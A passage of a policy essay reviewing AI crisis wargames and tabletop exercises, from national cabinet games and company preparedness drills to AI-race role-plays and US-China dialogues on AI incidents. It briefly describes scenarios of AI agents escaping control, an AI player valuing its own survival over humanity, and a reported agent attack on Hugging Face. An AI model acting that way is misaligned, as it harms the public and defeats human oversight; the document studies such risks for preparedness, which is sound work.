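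The officials played members of a cabinet. In turn one, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In turn two, an equally capable competing model with few safety restrictions appears. Its developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

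In turn one, the cabinet can put pressure on the developer. A minister could, for example, threaten to withhold money until it blocks the criminals' accounts. In turn two, that pressure is useless because the criminals can switch to a model running on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Officials can then see which of their first ideas depended on one company's cooperation.

Shamir and colleagues list the issues that took up most of the discussion:

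- When do AI-enabled attacks amount to a national crisis, and when are they a routine problem for the cyber agency?
- Should the government act against a company it has promoted, and so admit its own mistake and damage a strategic asset?
- How should it manage risks it can't measure, when the only assessments come voluntarily from the developer and may be biased?
- What can it do about misuse of an open-weight model?
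- How should it protect critical infrastructure? Proposals ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems.
- Can it use the attention and money that a crisis brings to build something lasting?
- Should it share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies, or widely, even with possible adversaries?

The officials spent time debating what kind of event they faced when they could have been responding to it. They wanted thresholds, agreed in advance, at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. But in the game of the early 1960s, the NATO allies just argued about the stages they had agreed on. A threshold such as "severe disruption" would invite the same argument. There would be less to argue about if officials could count what the threshold measures, such as the number of hospitals that have turned away emergency patients,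 though ministers would still have to trust the count.

They also wanted regular reviews of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure are to AI-enabled attack. Without these reviews, they could not tell what to protect first. They found specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than a general warning or silence. They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, and their own experts to evaluate AI models. They also wanted developers to provide information regularly, which governments could demand in return for public funding and contracts.

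The last of these would help with FlowGPT but hardly at all with its rival, whose developer may have no public money to lose and may not know who is using its model. Reviews and good advice would help in both turns, which is a reason for a government that can make only a few preparations to start with them.

Each country had its own session, in which the players formed a single cabinet. These therefore appear to have been three one-country games, although they shared a scenario and their organisers came from several countries. Playing separately would have weakened the debate about sharing intelligence most, because each cabinet could decide what to give its allies but could not find out what it would get in return.

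The programme could still become the first half of a good joint exercise. About five officials from each of the three sessions, who had all played the same crisis at home, could meet for a fourth. They could begin by comparing when each cabinet declared a national emergency. If the Dutch did so in turn one and the French waited until turn two, that difference could delay a common response by days. A facilitator could then tell the German team that its government had known about the attacks for a week and ask when it would have told the others. Allies have less reason than rivals to hide the answer, though a government that had invested in the company might still hesitate to give it.

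### Exercises with and within the companies

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between companies and the US cyber agency CISA, has run exercises with officials and AI companies. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 people from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop about a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. That September it held a second exercise, set in the financial sector, at the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Scale AI. Officials wrote down a procedure after the exercises.

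CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. About 150 specialists from American agencies, companies and foreign partners contributed to it through the exercises. The playbook explains what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA had already planned the playbook before the first exercise, but the exercises let the people who would use the procedure comment on it before it was final.

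The playbook has limits in an AI emergency because sharing is voluntary, so a company that fears embarrassment can keep quiet. CISA also wrote it mainly for cybersecurity incidents, such as tampering with a model, whereas the Robot Insurgency agents had escaped everyone's control. Still, a procedure for receiving technical evidence from a company would be useful in either case, and a government would need one before it could pass that evidence to a foreign counterpart.

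Companies also run their own exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They consider a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water the most likely cause. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss various scenarios in preparedness exercises and said it did not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

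According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws Washington would turn to after a disaster. A government that had not rehearsed could then have to rely on the same companies for facts about the emergency and for proposals on how to regulate them.

### How far to trust the findings that recur

The players kept running into the same difficulties. They could not say when an incident had become a crisis, they relied on what AI companies chose to tell them, and they considered coordination with allies too slow or too weak. The agreement between reports could partly come from the organisers, who wrote the scenarios, chose most of the players and interpreted the discussions.

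The games' findings depend most on their scenarios. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players did not know who the culprit was and had to discuss how to respond to that uncertainty. They concluded that the government needs to identify culprits quickly. They may well be right, but players who had known the culprit from the start would have asked for something else first. To find out how much identification helps, RAND would have to tell some groups who the culprit is and see whether they do better. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs of this kind, in which players could analyse the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

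The FlowGPT scenario also built in the officials' reliance on the developer, since it gave the government no trustworthy way of assessing the model itself. This is still the best supported of the recurring findings. The same problem arose in Two Moonshots, where the company was claiming a triumph instead of explaining a failure. There is also evidence from outside the games, as it was OpenAI that concluded its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

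Shamir and colleagues' finding about allies, that international negotiations were too slow during the FlowGPT crisis, has the least support. If each session contained only one country's officials, they had nobody to negotiate with, so the slowness must have come from the script or from what the players expected of their allies. Experienced officials probably know how slow such negotiations are, but they could not learn anything new about them from a single-country game, whereas the players in Atlantic Storm did when two of the countries closed their borders.

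The choice of players could push the results in the same direction. RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or national security, then added people recommended by those officials and by its own experts. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but people who think AGI is far-fetched are less likely to be recommended or to agree to play. They might have told the others that existing emergency plans were good enough.

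RAND's notetakers record issues, "capabilities" the government should acquire and "playbooks" it should write, whether players raise them explicitly or the discussion only implies them. Nearly any conversation would yield a long list of things to buy and plans to draft. A finance ministry could not tell from such a list which item to pay for first, or how many players would have opposed it. The organisers could learn more by asking every player to write down a decision privately before and after the discussion, then publishing the numbers.

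The organisers also stand to gain from some of the conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, whose job is to test AI models, helped to develop exercises that ended with a call for governments to have independent testers. RAND, which analyses policy, has regularly concluded from its games that governments need more analysis. This does not make either conclusion wrong, but both would be more persuasive coming from an organisation with nothing to gain.

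A separate American exercise gives a little support. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) workshop had attendees of a technology symposium in Washington respond to a simulated crisis at an AI laboratory that might have lost control of a system. Some played American agencies and others foreign actors, including China. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The organiser and scenario were different from RAND's, but people who choose to attend such a workshop in Washington probably resemble RAND's players, and the designers drew on the same public debate about AI risk.

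RAND discloses that it funded Robot Insurgency from its own income and from gifts, some of which were made or recommended by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of these donors support other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. They could still affect which questions get studied, because a donor worried about rogue AI will more readily pay for a game about it than for one about a faulty benefits system.

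RAND paid for Societal Warfare from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts. Its recommendations resemble those from the donor-funded games, including faster identification of culprits and closer contact with AI developers. This similarity is weak evidence against the idea that the donors shaped the results, though the method, which was the same in both cases, could still have influenced them.

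## Role-playing games of the AI race

In role-playing games of the AI race, people play rival countries and companies over several simulated years. They can negotiate, make promises and break them, whereas the players in RAND's games had no foreign government to make a deal with. Role-playing games therefore offer some evidence about when players reach agreements, as well as how they react to a shock.

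Two of the best-known role-playing games of the AI race are Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, and an exercise from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. Both are wargames, although their organisers call them tabletop exercises. People take part as individuals rather than in government delegations, so an academic from Oxford might play the president of China.

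### How Intelligence Rising works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes two versions of a role-playing game. In the first, players chose their own roles and could try almost anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. To keep play realistic but not too cautious, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely.

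In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The story ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, but a universal basic income kept most people content. Somebody had apparently built AGI, and sources in the story were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe.

The organisers held about 30 events in these first years, with between 3 and 70 participants, but the free-form games varied too much to show patterns. In 2019 they designed a structured version for eight players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. A turn goes roughly like this:

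1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team picks its policy actions, such as a new regulation, a tariff or a spying operation. It gets only two per turn, so it has to decide what matters most.
3. Each team assigns its AI researchers, which the rules call "talent", to projects. It can do this openly or in secret. A "technology tree" shows which technologies a team must develop before it can start on others.
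4. The players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to find out whether it succeeds.
5. The facilitator works out the results of all the teams' actions together and describes the new state of the world.

Each team commits to its choices before seeing what the others have chosen. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The 2019 version added a measure of global instability called "world chaos".

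Dice determine whether research succeeds, but the facilitator decides most political outcomes. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another facilitator might have had China spend more on its own chips instead. In the debrief, the organisers reveal whatever was secret and ask players to record any rulings they disagree with. This helps the facilitator improve the next game but doesn't change the outcome of the one just played.

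### Races and agreements in 43 games

After the first few structured games, Avin and colleagues reported that almost all players kept spending whatever they could on more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. They also reported that cooperation on safety, along with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, benefited everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. These findings are consistent if the players made deals about safety and the uses of AI but did not limit the pace of research.

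Players reached agreements more easily when they were already inclined to cooperate, or when they started early and kept building on what they had agreed. A shared threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system nearing completion, also helped, and sometimes led players to forgive earlier spying and sabotage.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable.

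These findings are the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators, gathered in a structured review led by an expert in drawing out people's judgements. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes one result, that a race "generally emerges" between technology firms, which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. It is unclear how many of the 43 games "generally" refers to, since it could mean 25 or 40.

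The facilitators' memories are least reliable about agreements, because a pact that collapsed dramatically is easier to remember than one that held. A notetaker could solve this by recording every deal, including who made it, in which turn, whether it lasted and whether anyone secretly broke it. Such records from 43 games would show whether early deals really last longer and whether players make more deals after an accident.

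The game's design also explains some of the findings. One of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and designers who want to teach that races are dangerous will naturally make them dangerous in the game. The finding that races are destabilising therefore adds little. Players' responses to the danger are more informative because the rules don't require them to make a deal, but those responses still depend on who is playing. In one game, the person playing China had played before and began by putting large resources into secret moves while others were still learning the rules.

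### The AI 2027 games

The AI Futures Project's exercise is based on its scenario AI 2027, in which AI systems that improve other AI systems lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The group says a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running a copy.

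Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, so a four-hour game has time for at most eight rounds, or about two years if each covers three months.

Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice determined its values. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. A player with such values makes negotiation harder than it was for Avaria and Belmora in the invented payments crisis, where no player wanted the talks to fail. An AI player with hostile goals can gain from a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, and both teams may be relying on it for advice.

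The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Past players include journalists, congressional staff, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with somebody developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

The Project does not say how many of the games included an agreement to slow down, and a count is hard to find elsewhere. If most games end in superintelligence, a pause lasted to the end in at most a minority of them. Shorter slowdowns may have been common, and some may have given players time to make the AI safer.

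A player's account of two variants suggests why some pauses succeed. In "Plan A", the American government is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, but the AIs won easily because China had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unconcerned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the Project, thought that China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. These are single games, and the organisers set the two governments' attitudes in advance, but the other players decided for themselves what to accept.

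### When a deal is worth making

Timing, accidents and a lead in the race could all affect whether players agree to slow down, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points. Whoever wins the race takes them all, unless the AI escapes control and both sides get nothing. A deal to slow down removes that risk and lets the two sides share the points.

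| Situation | Front-runner's chance of winning | Risk that AI escapes control | Value of racing to front-runner | Value of racing to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with both sides level | 50% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Late, with one side ahead | 80% | 5% | 76 | 19 |
| Late, after a serious accident | 80% | 50% | 40 | 10 |

In the second row, for example, the front-runner has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 95 per cent chance that the AI stays under control, so racing is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100, or 76 points. An equal share of the benefits is worth only 50, so the front-runner would refuse it. Both sides would accept an equal share in the first and third rows.

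The front-runner might still accept 78 points and leave 22 for its rival, since both would then do slightly better than by racing. But the two sides together gain only 5 points from this deal, so a small doubt that the other will keep its word is enough to prevent it. The total gain is just as small in the first row, but there the two sides can settle on equal shares without arguing about who deserves more, which is the kind of focal point Schelling described.

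"Optimal China" resembles the second row, since China's fear of AI did not change what the Americans thought they would gain by racing. In "Plan A" the Americans themselves believed the risk was high, as both sides do in the third row. The deal depends on the front-runner's own estimate of the risk, which a government could revise before an accident if it saw evidence it trusted. This is an argument for having experts from both countries examine AI failures together, well before a crisis.

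Players can also agree to a pause and then fail to keep it. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game about AGI and animal welfare that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. A pause in AI development did not last, China began stockpiling food for a war, and both runs of the game ended in escalation between the United States and China. The players knew far more about campaigning for animals than about arms control, so their pause may have collapsed for reasons that experienced diplomats would have anticipated.

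### Deals made in an afternoon

Players can promise a pause much more easily than a real president can, because the games leave out much of domestic politics. Adler's game had a president but, by his description, nobody to play the voters or donors who might object. In Intelligence Rising, the companies are separate teams and can resist their governments, but a team can sign an agreement without getting it through a legislature or facing an election afterwards.

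Checking whether the other side has kept a promise also works differently in the game than in real negotiations. Teams in Intelligence Rising can cheat by doing research in secret. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a five or a six, and a team that has promised to stop secretly puts two dice on it. Both dice fail 44 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3), and the other teams then see nothing, just as they would if the team had kept its word. Real governments face the same difficulty, but they can inspect data centres, and arguments over who may inspect what could take up most of a real negotiation. The game's facilitator also reveals all the secrets in the debrief, which no one will do for Washington and Beijing.

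Players face few consequences for breaking a promise once the game is over, which could bias the results in either direction. They might sign deals too readily because nothing real is at stake, or break them too readily because they won't need the other players' trust after the last turn. Organisers could test the second possibility by not telling players which turn is the last. If fewer deals then collapsed near the end, the game's format probably contributed to the betrayals in games where players knew the last turn.

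When a turn covers a year, 20 minutes of bargaining represents months of diplomacy, so the games also cannot show whether two governments could reach a crisis agreement within hours. They can suggest which terms each side would want and what would make it abandon the talks.

The organisers can fairly answer most of these objections by saying that they are looking for options and obstacles and do not claim to predict what governments will do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an essay from the AI Futures Project, makes a similar case for written scenarios. It argues that many AI policies have weak points that show up as soon as somebody tries to write a plausible story in which the policies work. A game can reveal the weak points of an agreement in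 the same way, with the advantage that the players have a reason to exploit them.

The reply is incomplete because Avin and colleagues also claim some forecasting value for role-play, citing experiments on real conflicts. It also does not settle which obstacles a facilitator will find plausible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Its staff therefore have a view on whether slowing down is wise, and they decide what happens in the games when players try it. The AI Futures Project says it was not aiming for any particular ending when it wrote AI 2027. But about 25 earlier exercises informed that scenario, and the current exercise starts from it, so the games are not independent confirmation of the forecast.

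An obstacle found in a game is useful if people who were not there can check it. A negotiator could, for example, work on what China could offer an American government that is ahead and unworried, without believing anything else about the game. The organisers would make this easier by publishing the terms of the deals their players reached and what broke each one. A government preparing for a crisis could then start from a draft agreement that rival players had already tried to cheat on.

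## Exercises between rival governments

In 2011, American and Chinese officials played two crisis games together about cyberattacks. These games are the closest precedent for a joint AI exercise, because the same two governments would have to manage many AI emergencies, and cyberattacks raise the same doubts as AI emergencies about who is responsible.

### The cyber games of 2011

The Washington think tank CSIS ran the games with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security. The Guardian revealed the games in April 2012, and most of the public detail comes from its article. According to the version republished in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, State Department and Pentagon officials played with Chinese counterparts. The aim was to prevent a sudden military escalation if either side felt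 under attack. Space Daily describes the format as Track 1.5 and reports that the games also gave people from American intelligence agencies contact with the Chinese.

The first game took place in Beijing in June and the second in Washington in December, according to International Business Times' *U.S. And China Hold Secret Cyber War Games*. In the first, both sides described what they would do after an attack by a virus like Stuxnet, which had recently damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Reports disagree about the second. Army Technology reports that each team responded to an attack by the other, while ITPro's *US and China stage cyber war simulations* reports that the attack came from a third country. The difference matters to anyone copying the format, because an outside attacker gives the teams a common problem, whereas teams that have to imagine attacking each other may spend the day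 on real grievances.

Jim Lewis of CSIS said the first game went well and the second "not so well", according to TheBlaze (2012). He said the Americans looked for ways to change China's behaviour, while the Chinese justified it and felt that the United States treated them unfairly. He also thought Beijing had concluded that the balance of power was moving in its favour. The Americans therefore learned something about Chinese attitudes, and the Chinese presumably learned how angry Washington was about industrial spying, but neither lesson would help a duty officer work out whom to call.

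The organisers planned a third session for May 2012. The two governments set up an official working group on cyber issues in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for ChinaTalk in 2026, calls this agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The games may have prepared some officials for the negotiation, but an American threat of sanctions in the summer of 2015 better explains its timing.

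In December 2015 the two governments decided to hold a joint tabletop exercise on cybercrime the following spring and to work out procedures for a hotline. As with the leaders' game in The Hague, the exercise followed some political agreement.

### A pilot killed by an algorithm

Unofficial talks on military AI have gone into more detail. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a series of talks in which American and Chinese experts with close government ties began discussing AI around 2018. The article doesn't name the organisers. Its sources are Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior US official.

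In one role-play, which used invented country names such as Blue-Land and Green-Land, one country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. An algorithm's mistake had caused the attack, which nobody had ordered. But the players realised that in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, neither side would believe the other's claim that it was an accident.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a weapon from Avaria kills a Belmoran pilot, and Belmora thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Avaria says it was an accident. It would certainly say so if that were true, but it might also say so 95 per cent of the time if the attack were deliberate. The statement should therefore raise Belmora's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 51 per cent.

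Now suppose Avaria supports its claim with test records and a credible investigation. If an innocent Avaria could produce these 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent, Belmora's estimate of the probability of an accident should rise from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent. If Belmora distrusted Avaria so deeply that it started at 10 per cent, the same evidence would raise its estimate only to 47 per cent, and it would still think an accident less likely than not.

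The experts responded by turning from general principles to how militaries test AI weapons and investigate accidents. Neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its military, so the experts worked on standards for inquiries that each country would run itself. They wanted each side to trust the other to find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The American participants planned to finalise the proposed standards at a meeting in Thailand in May 2024. They met Pentagon officials beforehand and were due to report back afterwards.

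This is a good example of an exercise changing what people work on. The evidence is one-sided, though, because the anonymous American was the one who called the role-play an eye-opener for the Chinese. Some Chinese experts remain wary of such detail. Sun Chenghao, who has recommended joint crisis simulations, wrote that on military matters the two countries should deepen the principles they already share before rushing into technical cooperation. His essay is in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

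Discussing details can also start quarrels. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a safety level of 75 per cent would be enough. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking. A statement of principles would have avoided that exchange, but each military needs to know what error rate the other would accept.

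### Scenarios at Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run another Track 2 dialogue since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026. In the 2025 Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, American and Chinese participants described how they had used games in the dialogue.

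Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, started with simple hypotheticals to get people away from their prepared positions. These covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-enabled disinformation, and AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready to talk about nuclear weapons, and found that a scenario made it possible. Later, when the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. They faced a conventional war in which an AI-enabled mistake threatened to cause an escalation that neither side wanted. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake.

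Mixed teams suit a dialogue meant to keep its members talking. A Chinese expert who helps an American work out how to calm a crisis will learn how that American reasons, and neither has to defend their country's position. But the players cannot learn how the other side would behave as an opponent. In the payments crisis, Avaria wrongly assumed that Belmora would deny everything. A mixed team would have had a Belmoran in the room to correct that assumption, but Avaria's real ministers would not.

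The two sides took turns presenting scenarios, and Schneider found the choice of scenario informative because each side proposed the dangers that worried it most. Governments could exchange scenarios even if they never played a game. If American officials kept proposing stolen models and Chinese officials kept proposing accidents near Taiwan, each side would know which incidents the other was likely to treat as urgent.

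Lu Chuanying, a Chinese player and cybersecurity expert, said the discussions helped him understand how a conflict involving AI might develop. He came to see AI as bringing both faster information and new uncertainty, and concluded that both militaries should restrain themselves. In cyber diplomacy, he said, governments had spent years on norms for responsible behaviour but couldn't verify compliance and ended up accusing each other. He thought AI safety offered easier common ground because it is more technical and neither side wants to lose control of its systems.

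Other methods may have mattered as much as the games. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful early documents were memos in which each side described how AI systems can fail. If one side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, it has a reason to cut corners on safety, and the memos weakened that reason. The members published nothing for the first few years. They also had dinners together before the pandemic forced them online, and Meserole credits the friendships they formed with keeping the talks going.

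Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said the dialogue had built trust among the experts, but that worsening relations between the governments had limited its progress. New sanctions made each meeting harder. Nobody has tested whether the trust would help in an emergency, when other people would make the decisions.

### Whether the talks reached the leaders

Participants in both dialogues believe they have influenced presidents. An American in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2 work. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials needed help before they felt able to recommend it to their leaders. Former officials could also brief their old colleagues informally.

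This is plausible, but the participant was judging their own work, and there are other strong explanations. ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI a year earlier. Biden signed a major executive order on AI two weeks before the summit, and China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days after the order. Both governments also needed topics where they could show progress. The talks may have shaped what officials proposed to say about AI, even if the leaders would have discussed it anyway.

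The Brookings–Tsinghua group has a somewhat better claim to have influenced government policy. By spring 2024 its members had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in similar words that November. But the United States had already adopted this rule for itself in 2022, so at most the dialogue helped show that China would accept it too. A Chinese official's memo citing the dialogue would settle the matter, but such memos seldom become public.

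Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated for the government, and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on nearly every subject. Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so the numbers are only suggestive. Bad experiences may have discouraged the former officials, but they have also seen how governments handle good ideas.

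### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks have moved more slowly than the unofficial ones.

| Date | Step | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | When to meet again |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use | How either side could check |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI | Its agenda and members |
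| September 2026 | The governments announce an incident channel | What counts as an incident and who answers |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A written text on military AI |

The Geneva talks went poorly partly because, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. An exercise with the same mismatch would have the same problem, since an American engineer who wanted to compare agent logs would get little from a Chinese diplomat who was there to object to chip controls.

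After the Beijing summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the new dialogue but gave no agenda for it. In September the governments agreed on the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

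By November the main details were still missing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced AI.

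Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

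Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. He wanted governments to do this "homework before paying a terrible price". An exercise could help by presenting American and Chinese players with such a scenario, such as an air-defence system that fires by itself under an order a human gave six hours earlier. If the American players said a human was involved and the Chinese players disagreed, both governments would learn that they interpret their agreed wording differently.

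By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the two governments had held or scheduled an official joint exercise on an AI emergency. They probably hadn't held one, because they were still deciding what their channel was for, but they might have done so in secret, as they did with the cyber games.

### Playing in parallel

Just before the Beijing summit, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, including "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her proposal, which leaves open how a parallel exercise would work. One workable design has five steps:

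1. Experts from both countries write a scenario and a short list of questions, and both governments approve them.
2. Each government plays the scenario at home on the same day, with its own officials and real procedures.
3. Each fills in an agreed form stating when it would have warned the other side, who would have called, what information it would have requested and which actions it would have held back.
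4. The governments exchange the forms at the same moment, so that neither can copy the other's answers.
5. A small group from both countries meets to discuss the differences.

Suppose Avaria and Belmora play a scenario with six events, three hours apart. In the first, an AI agent from an Avarian company breaks into a Belmoran website. In the fifth, a Belmoran hospital has to close. Belmora writes on its form that it would expect a warning after event two, but Avaria writes that it would have called after event five. The exercise has revealed a nine-hour gap in which Belmora would be waiting for a call that Avaria did not think it owed. If the agent's copies doubled every hour, there would be about 500 times as many by the end of the gap.

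Experts already disagree about where on this ladder a warning belongs. In VOA's coverage, Paul Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites could be enough, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Both are Americans, so two governments could easily disagree more.

With parallel play, nobody needs a visa, ministers can take part for an hour, and they can argue without foreigners watching. It also fits the approach that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, in which neither side makes its safety measures conditional on a concession from the other. They borrow the word "parallel" from the analyst Matt Sheehan. A government that needs to look tough at home could more easily defend running its own exercise than inviting its rival to join one.

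The biggest loss is that the governments cannot react to each other. If Avaria and Belmora had each played the payments crisis alone from a script, neither would have seen how its defensive measures looked from outside. Control teams in the two capitals could restore some of this interaction by passing messages during play, but every message would need to be clearly marked as part of an exercise.

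The players would also make few contacts, since only the small group in step five would meet. Nobody could check whether the answers on the forms were true. Avaria might claim that it would have called after event one just to look responsible. A surprise drill on the incident channel could expose some false answers, and a real incident would expose others. Both governments could at least compare the forms with what actually happened.

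A full joint exercise would therefore teach them more, but parallel play is a reasonable first step for governments that would otherwise hold no exercise. They could repeat the scenario with the roles reversed, so that the agent came from a Belmoran company. If Belmora then also wanted to wait until event five, the disagreement would come from each government wanting early warnings from the other and more time for itself, rather than from differences in culture or doctrine.

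### Spies, silence and suspended talks

Intelligence officers will be interested in any exercise between rivals. The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to convey information and an intelligence report might reach Beijing's leaders faster. That reasoning works for information meant for the other side, such as how the US military tests its weapons, but not for what players reveal by accident, such as how long a cabinet takes to decide.

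Both sides can use these meetings to gather intelligence. In July 2026 former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they will be less open in a meeting that Americans have advertised as a source of intelligence.

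Participants' fear of repercussions may be a bigger obstacle than spying. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that researchers must be able to take part without worrying about political or regulatory consequences, or about future travel. If the best technical experts stay away, the remaining players will have to guess what an AI agent could do. Meeting in third countries or online can help, as can written approval of the exercise from both governments.

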